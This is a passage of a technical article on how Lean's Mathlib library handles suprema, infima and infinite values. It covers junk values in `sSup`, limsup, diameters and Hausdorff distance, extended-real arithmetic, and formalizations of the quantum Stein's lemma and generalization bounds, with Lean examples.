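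Two of the four values in the earlier table for the interval [1, 2] were wrong for real-valued f, but all four are correct if f takes values in `EReal`. They stay correct when s is empty or f is unbounded, since the notation then gives the textbook values ⊥ and ⊤.

In `ENNReal`, as on the reals, a point outside s contributes 0 to a supremum. This does not change the supremum, because 0 is the least element of `ENNReal`. The same is true in ℝ≥0, at least when f is bounded above on s. Infima in ℝ≥0 are still wrong, because points outside s contribute 0 to them too.

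The distance from a point to a set, which was always 0 on the reals, shows the difference. Mathlib has a real-valued distance `dist` and an extended one, `edist`, with values in `ENNReal`:

```lean
⨅ y ∈ s, dist x y
⨅ y ∈ s, edist x y
```

For x = 5 and s = [1, 2], the first expression is 0 and the second is 3. If s is empty, the second is ⊤. The two lines differ by one letter, so a reader has to check the type of the values before relying on the notation.

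### Conversions that bring the 0 back

A theorem about real numbers often needs a real result at the end. The function `EReal.toReal` leaves finite values unchanged and sends both ⊤ and ⊥ to 0. `ENNReal.toReal` also sends ⊤ to 0. If s is a set of reals, we can take its supremum in `EReal` and convert the result:

- If s is nonempty and bounded above, the result is the least upper bound.
- If s is empty, the supremum is ⊥ and the result is 0.
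- If s is unbounded above, the supremum is ⊤ and the result is again 0.

These are exactly the values of Mathlib's real `sSup`, so a definition that passes through `EReal` and ends in `toReal` has all the junk values of the real supremum. Such a definition still fixes the restricted notation. For example, the supremum of −x over [1, 2] is −1 in `EReal` and remains −1 after `toReal`, whereas the restricted supremum in ℝ is 0.

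The lemmas about `toReal` in Mathlib have the hypotheses one would expect. For example, x ≤ y implies `x.toReal ≤ y.toReal` if x isn't ⊥ and y isn't ⊤. Both conditions matter. From 3 ≤ ⊤ one would get 3 ≤ 0, and from ⊥ ≤ −2 one would get 0 ≤ −2. Lean can disprove the version without hypotheses:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ x y : EReal, x ≤ y → x.toReal ≤ y.toReal := by
  intro h
  have h1 := h 1 ⊤ le_top
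  rw [EReal.toReal_one, EReal.toReal_top] at h1
  norm_num at h1
```

The test for real suprema, replacing the expression with 0, also works for `toReal`. It turns `x.toReal ≤ 5` into 0 ≤ 5, so this bound doesn't rule out x = ⊤, whereas `x ≤ 5` in the extended type does. An author should therefore state an upper bound before converting. If the real number is needed, the author can also state separately in the theorem that x isn't ⊤.

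Conversion in the other direction can also lose information. `ENNReal.ofReal` sends a real number x to max(x, 0), so every negative number becomes 0. For example, x has no minimum over ℝ, but `⨅ x : ℝ, ENNReal.ofReal x` is 0, and every x ≤ 0 attains it. This gives the minimization problem infinitely many false minimizers, compared with one when the infimum is taken in ℝ.

`ENNReal.ofReal` can also turn a false inequality into a true one. `ENNReal.ofReal a ≤ ENNReal.ofReal b` is true for a = −1 and b = −2, because both sides are 0, but −1 ≤ −2 is false. This doesn't happen with quantities that can't be negative, such as distances. If a quantity might be negative, `EReal` is safer, because the conversion from ℝ leaves its value unchanged.

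A third trap involves only the order of two steps. Here are two ways to write the supremum of the natural numbers as an extended real:

```lean
((⨆ n : ℕ, (n : ℝ) : ℝ) : EReal)
⨆ n : ℕ, ((n : ℝ) : EReal)
```

The first expression takes the supremum in ℝ, gets 0, and converts this to the extended real 0. The second converts each number and then takes the supremum, which is ⊤. Lean displays a conversion as an upward arrow, so the only visible difference is whether the outer arrow comes before or after the supremum sign.

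Breitner (2024), in *WithTop.coe_iSup or WithTop.coe_ciSup*, quotes Mathlib's lemma `WithTop.coe_iSup`. By this lemma, if the values of f have an upper bound, converting their supremum to `WithTop` gives the same result as converting each value first and then taking the supremum. The set of all natural numbers has no upper bound, and the two results for it are 0 and ⊤. The index type can be empty, because `WithTop` keeps the original supremum of ∅. `WithBot` changes that supremum, so the corresponding lemma, `WithBot.coe_sSup'`, also assumes that the set is nonempty. Converting from ℝ to `EReal` involves both `WithTop` and `WithBot`, so the equality there needs both conditions.

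Breitner noticed that the lemma's name, `coe_iSup`, lacks the c that marks such conditions, so it ought to be `coe_ciSup`. Someone who relies on the names would expect `coe_iSup` to hold for every function.

### Arithmetic with infinity

No choice of values for ⊤ − ⊤ or ⊥ + ⊤ preserves all the usual rules of arithmetic. Lean's functions are total, so Mathlib has to choose anyway:

| Expression | Value in `ENNReal` | Value in `EReal` |
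|---|---|---|
| ⊤ − ⊤ | 0 | ⊥ |
| 3 − ⊤ | 0 | ⊥ |
| 3 − 5 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 · ⊤ | 0 | 0 |
| ⊥ + ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊥ |

In `ENNReal`, Mathlib defines a − b as the smallest d with a ≤ d + b. Thus ⊤ − ⊤ = 0 because ⊤ ≤ 0 + ⊤, and 3 − 5 = 0 because 3 ≤ 0 + 5. Since ⊥ is 0 in `ENNReal`, ⊥ + ⊤ = ⊤. In `EReal`, ⊥ is −∞, and adding it to anything gives ⊥. Subtraction there means adding the negative, so ⊤ − ⊤ = ⊤ + ⊥ = ⊥.

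Some of these values are junk values too. Every set has a true supremum in the extended types, but a statement that subtracts two extended quantities needs the same scrutiny as one that takes a real supremum. For example, `x - y ≤ 5` is provable in either type when x and y are both ⊤.

Cancellation also fails, since a + ⊤ and b + ⊤ are both ⊤ for all finite a and b. In `ENNReal`, (a + b) − b equals a when b is finite but 0 when b is ⊤. The rule (a − b) + b = a can fail even for finite numbers, since (3 − 5) + 5 is 5.

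`ENNReal` is a commutative semiring, so addition and multiplication follow the usual rules, including a(b + c) = ab + ac. This last rule fails in `EReal`. For example, if a = ⊤, b = 2 and c = −1, the left side is ⊤ · 1 = ⊤, but the right side is ⊤ + ⊥ = ⊥. This is a good reason to prefer `ENNReal` for quantities that are never negative.

Because ⊥ + ⊤ = ⊥, suprema and infima also behave differently under addition. On the reals, the rule sup(s + t) = sup s + sup t failed when one set had no supremum and the other had a nonzero one. For sets of reals with suprema taken in `EReal`, the rule always holds. If t is empty, so is s + t, and both sides are ⊥, even when the supremum of s is ⊤. The corresponding rule for infima still fails when s = ℝ and t = ∅, because the infimum of s + t is ⊤ but the sum of the infima is ⊥ + ⊤ = ⊥.

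As x grows, x · (π/x) stays equal to π, but Meiburg and colleagues point out that the two factors tend to ∞ and 0, whose product in Lean is 0. Multiplication on the extended reals is therefore not continuous, and the rule that the limit of a product is the product of the limits needs extra conditions. A proof usually has to treat infinite values as separate cases. Once a value is known to be finite, Lean's `lift` command can replace it with an ordinary real number, and the usual algebra applies again.

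### Relative entropy in the quantum Stein's lemma

The generalized quantum Stein's lemma is a good test of whether these drawbacks are worth accepting, because its statement contains a restricted infimum of a quantity that can be infinite. According to Meiburg and colleagues, a first proof appeared in 2010, and a 2023 paper pointed out a gap in it. Two new proofs followed in 2024. Meiburg and colleagues formalized the one by Hayashi and Yamasaki because the other uses infinite-dimensional spaces, which Mathlib supports less well.

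The lemma concerns an experimenter who receives n quantum systems. Either each of them is in the state ρ, or all n together are in some unknown state σ from a set Sₙ of alternatives. The experimenter performs a measurement with two outcomes, "ρ" and "not ρ". There are two possible errors:

- the outcome is "not ρ" although the state was ρ;
- the outcome is "ρ" although the state was one of the alternatives.

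The experimenter tolerates the first error with some fixed probability ε, strictly between 0 and 1, and chooses the measurement that makes the second as unlikely as possible in the worst case over Sₙ. The smallest achievable probability is βₙ. The lemma gives its exponential rate of decay:

lim −(1/n) log βₙ = lim (1/n) min D(ρₙ‖σ),

where ρₙ stands for n copies of ρ, the minimum is over σ in Sₙ, and D is the relative entropy. The sets Sₙ must be compact and convex, the combination of two alternatives must again be an alternative, and S₁ must contain a state of full rank. D(ρ‖σ) is finite for every σ of full rank, so this last condition keeps the right side finite.

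In Lean, Meiburg and colleagues state that both sequences converge to the same nonnegative real number, `rate`. The minimum in the second sequence is written as `⨅ σ ∈ IsFree, D(ρₙ‖σ)`, where `IsFree` is the set of alternatives and D takes values in `ENNReal`.

Ordinary coins are a special case of quantum states and make the effect of this choice easy to calculate. Let ρ be a fair coin, and let the alternatives be all coins that show heads with a probability q between 0.7 and 1. For one toss,

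D = −½ log(4q(1 − q)).

This is about 0.087 at q = 0.7 and grows with q. At q = 1 it is infinite, since a two-headed coin can never show tails. The minimum over the alternatives is therefore about 0.087.

| Definition | q = 0.7 | q = 1 | q outside [0.7, 1] | Infimum in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D in `ENNReal` | 0.087 | ⊤ | ⊤ | 0.087 |
| D in ℝ, with junk value 0 | 0.087 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the real version, the junk value of D would make the two-headed coin look identical to the fair one, which is the problem described in the first section. The restricted notation would also add a 0 for every coin that isn't an alternative, so removing q = 1 from the alternatives to make D finite on all of them would not help.

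The infimum over the reals would be 0 for any set of alternatives. If some state isn't in the set, the notation contributes a 0 for it, and this is the infimum because relative entropy is never negative. If every state is in the set, then ρₙ is too, and D(ρₙ‖ρₙ) = 0. The formal theorem would mean that βₙ never decays exponentially, which is false in general. Nobody could have proved this, so the error would at least have been discovered, perhaps after months of work.

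A junk value would have hidden the subtler errors. Equation (S59) in Hayashi and Yamasaki's proof subtracts two relative entropies and then treats the difference as an ordinary number, but the difference has no meaning if both are infinite. Lean didn't accept the step, and Meiburg and colleagues rewrote the argument to use only sums.

A later step of the proof assigns two quantities, R₁ and R₂, to each sequence of alternative states and requires sequences that make the gap R₂ − R₁ arbitrarily small. A lemma turns any sequence into another whose gap is smaller by a fixed factor. If the factor is 1/2 and the first gap is 8, applying the lemma repeatedly gives gaps of 4, 2, 1, and so on. Hayashi and Yamasaki start from an arbitrary sequence, but R₂ can be infinite while R₁ is finite, and half of an infinite gap is still infinite. The proof therefore has to start from a sequence for which R₂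 is finite.

Such a sequence is easy to find in this setting. Meiburg and colleagues call the problems minor imprecisions, and neither threatened the lemma. Still, they explain persuasively why they noticed. If D had been a real number with junk value 0, every gap would have been finite and the formalization would have confirmed an argument that skipped a case. They say they could not have caught the error that way.

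The lemma's many infima and suprema also complicated the proof. A probability lies in [0, 1], but it can also appear in a proof as a real or complex number. For each change of type, Meiburg and colleagues had to prove that the orders agree and that the sets have suitable bounds, to show that the infimum stays the same.

Their proof was also incomplete in October 2025 because it still assumed several standard facts. One was the data processing inequality, which implies that adding noise to two states can't make them easier to tell apart. The choice of type matters for this assumption too. For example, D of a fair coin relative to a two-headed one is ⊤. If a faulty sensor reverses each result with probability 1/4, the fair coin still looks fair, but the two-headed coin shows heads with probability 3/4, and D falls to ½ log(4/3), about 0.144. With a junk value of 0 in place of ⊤, D would rise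 from 0 to 0.144, so the inequality would be false, and assuming it in Lean would make every statement provable.

The project has since filled these gaps. Its description of the code, Physlib's *Quantum Information in Lean*, dates the last of the missing standard results to April 2026. By then the library had become part of Physlib, a larger collection of formalized physics. In early May the library had about 2,100 theorems and 38,000 lines, up from about 1,000 theorems and 15,000 lines the previous October.

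Kasaura, Tsukamoto and colleagues (2026) give a different account in *Lean-Quantum*. In July, they said the earlier work still lacked the data processing inequality and presented their own proof as the last component. They may have been describing the 2025 version. The two efforts also overlap, since Physlib took over code on operator inequalities that it credits to Yamasaki, one of Kasaura's coauthors.

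Kasaura and colleagues handle infinity in a way that other projects could copy. They first prove the inequality for positive definite operators, where the quantities are finite and ordinary algebra works. They then introduce a version of the divergence with extended nonnegative values and extend the theorem to the remaining cases. The difficult analysis therefore does not involve ⊤, but the final statement covers the infinite cases correctly.

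Mathlib made the same choice for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the counterpart of D for ordinary probability distributions. Its `klDiv` takes values in `ENNReal` and is ⊤ when some event has positive probability under the first distribution but probability zero under the second.

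## Limits, diameters and norms defined through a supremum

Many Mathlib functions, like `finrank`, use a supremum or infimum in their definitions, so the junk value 0 can affect statements that contain neither `sSup` nor `⨆`.

### Limit superior and limit inferior

The limit superior, or limsup, of a bounded sequence is the largest number that its terms come arbitrarily close to infinitely often. The limit inferior, or liminf, is the smallest. For the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, …, the limsup is 1 and the liminf is −1.

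For a sequence `u` of real numbers, the definitions in Mathlib amount to this:

```lean
limsup u atTop = sInf {a | ∀ᶠ n in atTop, u n ≤ a}
liminf u atTop = sSup {a | ∀ᶠ n in atTop, a ≤ u n}
```

The expression `∀ᶠ n in atTop` means "for all n from some point on". The limsup is therefore the infimum of the eventual upper bounds, which are the numbers a such that u(n) ≤ a from some point on.

If u(n) = n, the sequence has no eventual upper bound because it outgrows every real number, so its limsup is the infimum of ∅, which is 0. If u(n) = −n, every real number is an eventual upper bound, so the limsup is the infimum of ℝ, which is also 0.

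| u(n) | Eventual upper bounds | limsup in Lean | limsup on paper | liminf in Lean | liminf on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | ∅ | 0 | +∞ | 0 | +∞ |
| −n | ℝ | 0 | −∞ | 0 | −∞ |
| n for even n, 5 for odd n | ∅ | 0 | +∞ | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | [−1, ∞) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, the limsup is smaller than the liminf.

A bound such as limsup u ≤ 1 normally means that, for every ε > 0, the terms are eventually below 1 + ε. In Lean it also holds for u(n) = n:

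```lean
open Filter

example : limsup (fun n : ℕ => (n : ℝ)) atTop ≤ 1 := by
  have h : {a : ℝ | ∀ᶠ n : ℕ in atTop, (n : ℝ) ≤ a} = ∅ := by
    ext a
    simp only [Set.mem_setOf_eq, Set.mem_empty_iff_false, iff_false,
      eventually_atTop]
    rintro ⟨N, hN⟩
    obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := exists_nat_gt a
    have h1 := hN (max N k) (le_max_left N k)
    have h2 : (k : ℝ) ≤ (max N k : ℕ) := by exact_mod_cast le_max_right N k
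    linarith
  rw [limsup_eq, h, Real.sInf_empty]
  norm_num
```

Most of the proof shows that there are no eventual upper bounds. The last two lines replace the limsup with the infimum of ∅ and check that 0 ≤ 1.

Textbooks often define the limsup differently, as the infimum over n of the supremum of all terms from u(n) onwards. Mathlib proves this formula only for complete lattices because, according to its documentation, a function such as 1/x can be unbounded as a whole but bounded from some point on. The formula gives the wrong value for 1 + 1/x. This function tends to 1 as x grows, so its limsup is 1, as Mathlib's definition gives. But for every c ≤ 0, the function is unbounded above on [c, ∞), so its real supremum there is 0, and the infimum of all these suprema is also 0.

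### The conditions on limsup lemmas

The infimum of the eventual upper bounds is a true infimum if this set is nonempty and has a lower bound. Mathlib has a predicate for each condition:

- `IsBoundedUnder (· ≤ ·) atTop u` means that u has an eventual upper bound.
- `IsCoboundedUnder (· ≤ ·) atTop u` means that the set of eventual upper bounds has a lower bound. For a real sequence, this holds when some number b satisfies u(n) ≥ b for infinitely many n, so it excludes sequences that tend to −∞.

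The second predicate is easy to misread because it contains the sign ≤ but excludes sequences that are too low. Lin (2025), in *Questions about IsCoboundedUnder*, took it to mean "frequently bounded from above" and asked why it is needed in `limsup_le_limsup`, the lemma that limsup u ≤ limsup v if u(n) ≤ v(n) from some point on. The condition is necessary on the reals, although another user thought it could be dropped. If u(n) = −n and v(n) = −1, then u(n) ≤ v(n) for all n ≥ 1, but limsup u is 0 and limsup v is −1.

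Nakade had run into the same problem in a 2023 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive. He was trying to prove that if every term of one sequence is at most the corresponding term of another, and the second sequence converges to r, then the first has limsup at most r. This is true on paper, but in Lean it is true only for r ≥ 0. For example, if the first sequence is −1 − n and the second is the constant −1, then r = −1, but the first sequence has limsup 0 in Lean.

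The next table lists some of Mathlib's lemmas, the conditions they need on the reals and, in the last column, what goes wrong without those conditions. "Cobounded" refers to the second predicate above, and the other conditions need to hold only from some point on.

| Lemma | What it proves | Conditions | Counterexample without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| `limsup_le_of_le` | If u(n) ≤ a eventually, then limsup u ≤ a | u cobounded | u(n) = −n, a = −1: 0 ≤ −1 |
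| `eventually_lt_of_limsup_lt` | If limsup u < b, then u(n) < b eventually | u bounded above | u(n) = n, b = 1 |
| `limsup_le_limsup` | If u(n) ≤ v(n) eventually, then limsup u ≤ limsup v | u cobounded, v bounded above | u(n) = 1, v(n) = n: 1 ≤ 0 |
| `liminf_le_limsup` | liminf u ≤ limsup u | u bounded above and below | n for even n, 5 for odd n: 5 ≤ 0 |
| `le_limsup_add` | limsup u + liminf v ≤ limsup (u + v) | u bounded above and cobounded, v bounded above and below | u(n) = 1, v(n) = n: 1 + 0 ≤ 0 |
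| `tendsto_of_liminf_eq_limsup` | If liminf u = limsup u = a, then u converges to a | u bounded above and below | u(n) = n, a = 0 |

These conditions hold for every sequence in a complete lattice, so Mathlib gives them a default proof, `isBoundedDefault`, and a user working in `EReal` never has to mention them. On the reals, the default proof works only if the condition is already among the hypotheses. Otherwise the user has to supply a proof.

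Changing finitely many terms of a sequence doesn't change its limsup, even when the limsup is a junk value, because the eventual upper bounds stay the same. If a sequence converges to a real number, its limsup is that number, because convergence implies both conditions.

The same issue arises in Fatou's lemma, which states that for nonnegative functions f₁, f₂, …, the integral of liminf fₙ is at most the liminf of the integrals. For a Lean library on statistical learning theory, described in *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) derived a real-valued version of the lemma from Mathlib's version for `ENNReal`. They had to add a coboundedness condition on the integrals, which they explain keeps the liminf of the integrals from being "the junk value 0 from an unbounded sequence".

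An example shows that the condition is necessary. On [0, 1], let fₙ be 1 + n² between 0 and 1/n, and 1 elsewhere. At each point the functions are eventually 1, so liminf fₙ is 1 and its integral is 1. The integral of fₙ is 1 + n² · (1/n) = 1 + n, which tends to infinity. On paper the lemma gives 1 ≤ +∞, but in Lean's reals it would give 1 ≤ 0, because the liminf of the integrals is 0 there.

### Diameters and distances between sets

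The diameter of a set is the supremum of the distances between its points. Mathlib first computes it in `ENNReal` and then converts it to a real number, which sends ⊤ to 0. It treats two other quantities in the same way:

```lean
Metric.diam s            = (EMetric.diam s).toReal
Metric.infDist x s       = (EMetric.infEdist x s).toReal
Metric.hausdorffDist s t = (EMetric.hausdorffEdist s t).toReal
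```

`infDist x s` is the distance from the point x to the set s, the infimum of the distances from x to the points of s. Mathlib takes this infimum in `ENNReal`, so `infDist` avoids the error that makes the hand-written version always 0. `hausdorffDist s t`, the Hausdorff distance, measures how far s and t are from coinciding. It is the larger of the supremum of the distances from points of s to t and the supremum of the distances from points of t to s.

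According to its documentation, Mathlib defines the real-valued diameter through the extended-valued one to handle cases where the diameter should be infinite. The documentation also describes the Hausdorff distance as often infinite, for instance when one set is bounded and the other isn't.

Here are some values on the real line, with the textbook value in parentheses where it differs:

| s | `diam s` | `infDist 5 s` | `hausdorffDist {5} s` |
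|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 (+∞) | 0 (+∞) |
| [1, 2] | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| [7, ∞) | 0 (+∞) | 2 | 0 (+∞) |

Mathlib gives the wrong diameter for an unbounded set but the right distance from a point to it. For the empty set, it gives the usual diameter of 0 but wrongly makes the distance from every point 0.

Consider the claim that a set of diameter at most 1 lies in a closed ball of radius 1. On paper, one picks any point of the set as the centre, and every other point is within distance 1 of it. If the set is empty, any ball will do. In Lean the claim is false, because ℝ has diameter 0:

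```lean
example : ¬ ∀ s : Set ℝ, Metric.diam s ≤ 1 →
    ∃ x, s ⊆ Metric.closedBall x 1 := by
  intro h
  obtain ⟨x, hx⟩ := h Set.univ
    (by rw [Metric.diam_univ_of_noncompact]; exact zero_le_one)
  have h2 : x + 2 ∈ Metric.closedBall x 1 := hx (Set.mem_univ _)
  rw [Metric.mem_closedBall, Real.dist_eq] at h2
  norm_num at h2
```

The proof applies the claim to all of ℝ and gets a ball with some centre x. The point x + 2 would have to lie in this ball, but its distance from x is 2.

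The pen-and-paper argument fails at the step that bounds the distance between two points by the diameter. Mathlib's lemma for this step, `dist_le_diam_of_mem`, requires the set to be bounded. An author can add this hypothesis to the claim or replace `Metric.diam s ≤ 1` with `EMetric.diam s ≤ 1`. The second option needs no boundedness hypothesis, because an extended diameter is at most d exactly when all pairwise distances are (`ediam_le_iff` in Mathlib).

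The old names, `metric.diam` and `emetric.diam`, obscured this choice. A set in an ordinary metric space can have infinite diameter, so the relevant distinction is between bounded and unbounded sets. Dillies (2022), in *docs#metric.diam vs docs#emetric.diam*, complained that the names suggested one version was for metric spaces and the other for extended metric spaces, where distances can be infinite, and proposed `diam` and `ediam` instead. Newer versions of Mathlib call the extended diameter `Metric.ediam`.

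The relevant condition for `infDist` is that the set is nonempty. Enlarging a set should never increase the distance to it, but the point 0 is at distance 0 from ∅ and distance 3 from {3}.

The Hausdorff distance in Mathlib doesn't even satisfy the triangle inequality in general. The sets {0} and {5} are at distance 5, but each has the junk distance 0 from ℝ, so the triangle inequality through ℝ would give 5 ≤ 0 + 0. Mathlib's lemma `hausdorffDist_triangle` therefore assumes that the extended distance between the first two sets is finite. This is enough because if the second and third sets are then infinitely far apart, so are the first and third, and the left side of the inequality is 0. Unbounded sets don't always cause problems. For example, the Hausdorff distance between the integers and ℝ is 1/2, both in ordinary mathematics and in Lean.

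### The operator norm

Some definitions contain a real infimum that can never take the junk value. One is the operator norm, which measures how much a linear map f between normed spaces can stretch a vector. Mathlib defines it for continuous linear maps:

```lean
‖f‖ = sInf {c | 0 ≤ c ∧ ∀ x, ‖f x‖ ≤ c * ‖x‖}
```

Mathlib defines the norm of a continuous linear map f as the infimum of the set of real numbers c ≥ 0 such that ‖f(x)‖ ≤ c‖x‖ for all x. For f(x) = 3x on the reals, the set is [3, ∞) and the norm is 3. The set is always bounded below by 0, and it is nonempty because every continuous linear map has such a c. The infimum therefore always exists, and Mathlib's main lemma about it, ‖f(x)‖ ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖x‖, has no hypotheses.

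The same formula would fail for linear maps in general. One example is differentiation of polynomials on [0, 1], where the norm of a polynomial is its largest absolute value. The polynomial xⁿ has norm 1 and its derivative nxⁿ⁻¹ has norm n, so no constant c works for every n. The set is therefore empty and its infimum is 0, and the main lemma would give n ≤ 0.

This can't happen in Mathlib, because each continuous linear map includes a proof of continuity, and no such proof exists for this map. As with `supOf`, the user has to provide a proof, but only once, when defining the map, rather than each time the norm appears.

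### Suprema over classes of functions

Statistical learning theory depends heavily on suprema without this protection. A learning algorithm uses n data points to choose a function from some class. The function's average error on those points may be lower than its expected error on new data, and the theory bounds this gap for all functions in the class at once.

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, formalized a standard bound of this kind. Let fᵢ be the functions in the class, x₁, …, xₙ the data points, and σ₁, …, σₙ signs, each 1 or −1. The bound involves two quantities:

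- The uniform deviation is the supremum over i of |average of fᵢ(xₖ) − expected value of fᵢ|.
- The empirical Rademacher complexity is the supremum over i of |average of σₖfᵢ(xₖ)|, averaged over all 2ⁿ choices of signs. It measures how well the class can match random noise.

The theorem states that the expected uniform deviation is at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity. In Lean, the definitions of both quantities use a real-valued supremum, `⨆ i`, so either quantity can be 0 when the class is unbounded.

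On the single data point x = 1, the class of functions wx with |w| ≤ W has Rademacher complexity W. If w can be any real number, the complexity should be infinite, but in Lean it is 0, the same as for the class that contains only the zero function.

The uniform deviation of this unbounded class is also 0 in Lean, so the theorem reduces to 0 ≤ 0. If the data points average 0.6 and their expected value is 0.5, the average of the function 1000x on the data is 100 more than its expected value. But a reader would conclude from the deviation of 0 that the average equals the expected value for every function in the class.

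For other unbounded classes the theorem becomes false. Let x be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let n = 1, and take the functions x + c for all integers c. Each function has expected value 1/2 + c and always deviates from it by exactly 1/2. The Rademacher complexity is the supremum of |x + c|, which is infinite in ordinary mathematics but 0 in Lean, so the theorem would give 1/2 ≤ 0.

Sonoda and colleagues exclude such classes by assuming that some number b satisfies |fᵢ(x)| ≤ b for all i and x. Textbooks usually make this assumption too, because the second half of the argument needs it to show that the uniform deviation exceeds twice the Rademacher complexity by ε or more with probability at most exp(−ε²n/(2b²)). The Lean theorems also assume that the class is nonempty, and that it is either countable or indexed by a set with a countable dense subset that, by continuity, determines the supremum.

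For linear functions, they put the bound into the type, much as Mathlib does for the operator norm. The weights are typed as vectors in a ball of radius W, and the data points as vectors in a ball of radius R. The values are then at most RW in absolute value, so the theorem that the complexity is at most RW/√n needs no separate boundedness hypothesis.

Zhang and colleagues needed a weaker assumption because they study least-squares regression, where the class may contain all linear functions. Their main error bound involves the supremum of |average of wₖh(xₖ)| over functions h whose root mean square on the data points is at most some radius r, where the wₖ are random noise. They assume that these values have an upper bound for every noise vector (`BddAbove`), explaining that Lean's supremum could otherwise be meaningless. They also assume that some function in the class has root mean square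 exactly r.

Anyone who applies the theorem can easily prove the `BddAbove` hypothesis, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the values are at most r times the root mean square of the noise. The linear regression theorem that Zhang and colleagues derive no longer contains this hypothesis.

Their version of Dudley's theorem has more places where an infinite value could become 0. The theorem concerns random variables X_t, one for each point t of a set s, that differ little when the points are close. If s has diameter at most D, it bounds the expected supremum of the X_t by

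12√2 · σ · ∫₀ᴰ √(log N(ε)) dε,

where σ controls how much the variables can differ and N(ε) is the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover s. In Lean, the hypotheses deal with four possible zeros:

- The supremum is `⨆ t ∈ s, X t ω`, so points outside s contribute 0. The theorem assumes that X_t is always 0 at some point of s, so the supremum is at least 0 anyway.
- The condition `Metric.diam s ≤ D` holds for every unbounded s. The theorem also assumes that s is totally bounded, which means that finitely many balls of any given radius cover it. Such a set is bounded.
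- The Lean definition replaces log N(ε) with 0 when N(ε) is infinite. Total boundedness excludes this too.
- The integral is a `toReal` of an extended one, and a separate hypothesis requires the extended one to be finite.

The last two zeros would make the theorem too strong instead of trivial, because they would be on the right side of the inequality. For example, let s be the natural numbers with distance 1 between any two. Let X₀ be 0 and let the other variables be independent coin flips worth 1 or −1. With infinitely many flips, the supremum is 1 with probability 1. No finite number of balls with a radius below 1 covers s, so the integral is infinite on paper but 0 in Lean. Without the assumption of total boundedness, the theorem would state that 1 ≤ 0.

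## Stating a supremum as a relation, and testing the statement

`sSup` needs junk values because it has to return a number for every set. Extended types avoid them by letting it return ±∞. Another option is to state, without using `sSup`, that a number `a` is the least upper bound of a set `s`. If `s` has no least upper bound, that statement is false for every `a`, so Lean doesn't need a default value.

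### Four relations between a set and a number

Mathlib has four relations of this kind. Their definitions, listed in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Order.Bounds.Defs*, amount to this:

```lean
IsGreatest s a  means  a ∈ s ∧ a ∈ upperBounds s
IsLeast s a     means  a ∈ s ∧ a ∈ lowerBounds s
IsLUB s a       means  IsLeast (upperBounds s) a
IsGLB s a       means  IsGreatest (lowerBounds s) a
```

The half-open interval [0, 1) has 0 as both its least element and its greatest lower bound. Its least upper bound is 1, but it has no greatest element.

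A proof of one of these relations also contains information about s. On the reals, it implies the following:

| Relation | s is nonempty | s is bounded above | s is bounded below | a is in s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `IsGreatest s a` | yes | yes | not always | yes |
| `IsLeast s a` | yes | not always | yes | yes |
| `IsLUB s a` | yes | yes | not always | not always |
| `IsGLB s a` | yes | not always | yes | not always |

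`IsLUB s a` implies that `s` is bounded above, because `a` is an upper bound. It also implies that `s` is nonempty, because ∅ has no least upper bound in ℝ.

In orders with a least element, such as ℝ≥0, the empty set has a least upper bound. Mathlib's lemma `IsLUB.nonempty` therefore assumes that the order has no least element, according to its entry on Loogle, another search engine for Lean libraries. If a statement is changed from ℝ to ℝ≥0, `IsLUB s a` no longer guarantees that s has an element. `IsGreatest s a` guarantees this in every order, because it requires a to be in s.

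On the reals, the relation is equivalent to an equation about `sSup` together with the two conditions that the equation lacks:

```lean
theorem isLUB_iff_sSup {s : Set ℝ} {a : ℝ} :
    IsLUB s a ↔ s.Nonempty ∧ BddAbove s ∧ sSup s = a := by
  constructor
  · intro h
    exact ⟨h.nonempty, h.bddAbove, h.csSup_eq h.nonempty⟩
  · rintro ⟨hne, hb, rfl⟩
    exact isLUB_csSup hne hb
```

Some rules that fail for `sSup` hold for `IsLUB` without extra hypotheses. If s and t have least upper bounds a and b, then s ⊆ t implies a ≤ b (`IsLUB.mono` in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Order.Bounds.Basic*). The counterexamples for `sSup` used s = ∅ and t = [1, ∞), which have no least upper bound, so the lemma doesn't apply to them. Similarly, the least upper bound of s ∪ t is max(a, b), whereas the unconditional rule for `sSup` is only an inequality.

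Newer versions of Mathlib also use the relation to define conditionally complete lattices. According to Loogle's entry for the class, two rules now replace the four for `sSup` and `sInf`. One is that `IsLUB s (sSup s)` holds whenever s is nonempty and bounded above. In Broshi's thread *iSup ≠ ⊤* (2026), Violeta Hernández called the supremum of the empty set "pretty much just a non-specified junk value" in most orders. Aaron Liu replied that this was why he preferred `IsGLB` to the functions.

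The relations are less convenient in formulas. One can write `sSup s + sSup t ≤ 5` directly, but with relations one must first name the two suprema, for example by assuming `IsLUB s a` and `IsLUB t b`, and then write `a + b ≤ 5`.

### One bound in four forms

The table compares four ways to state that the supremum of a set s of reals is at most 5, using four choices of s.

| Statement | [−5, −3] | ∅ | [1, ∞) | [1, 7] |
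|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sSup s ≤ 5` | true | true | true | false |
| `s.Nonempty ∧ BddAbove s ∧ sSup s ≤ 5` | true | false | false | false |
| `∃ a, IsLUB s a ∧ a ≤ 5` | true | false | false | false |
| `∀ x ∈ s, x ≤ 5` | true | true | false | false |

A user can't conclude from `sSup s ≤ 5` alone that every element of s is at most 5. They also have to prove that s is bounded above. The other three statements each imply that every element is at most 5. The versions with `Nonempty` and `IsLUB` are equivalent, and they also guarantee that s has an element.

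The last version doesn't mention a supremum, but it is equivalent to the textbook claim sup s ≤ 5 for every set s, including ∅, whose textbook supremum is −∞. It's usually the best way to state an upper bound. It also implies `sSup s ≤ 5`, by `Real.sSup_le`, because 5 isn't negative.

If the bound is −1 instead of 5, the first three versions are equivalent, because the junk value 0 fails the inequality. The version about elements still holds for ∅.

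Authors often assume `s.Nonempty` and `BddAbove s` and conclude only `sSup s ≤ 5`. The user then has to prove both conditions to get a bound on the elements of `s`. If the conditions are part of the conclusion instead, the author has to prove them.

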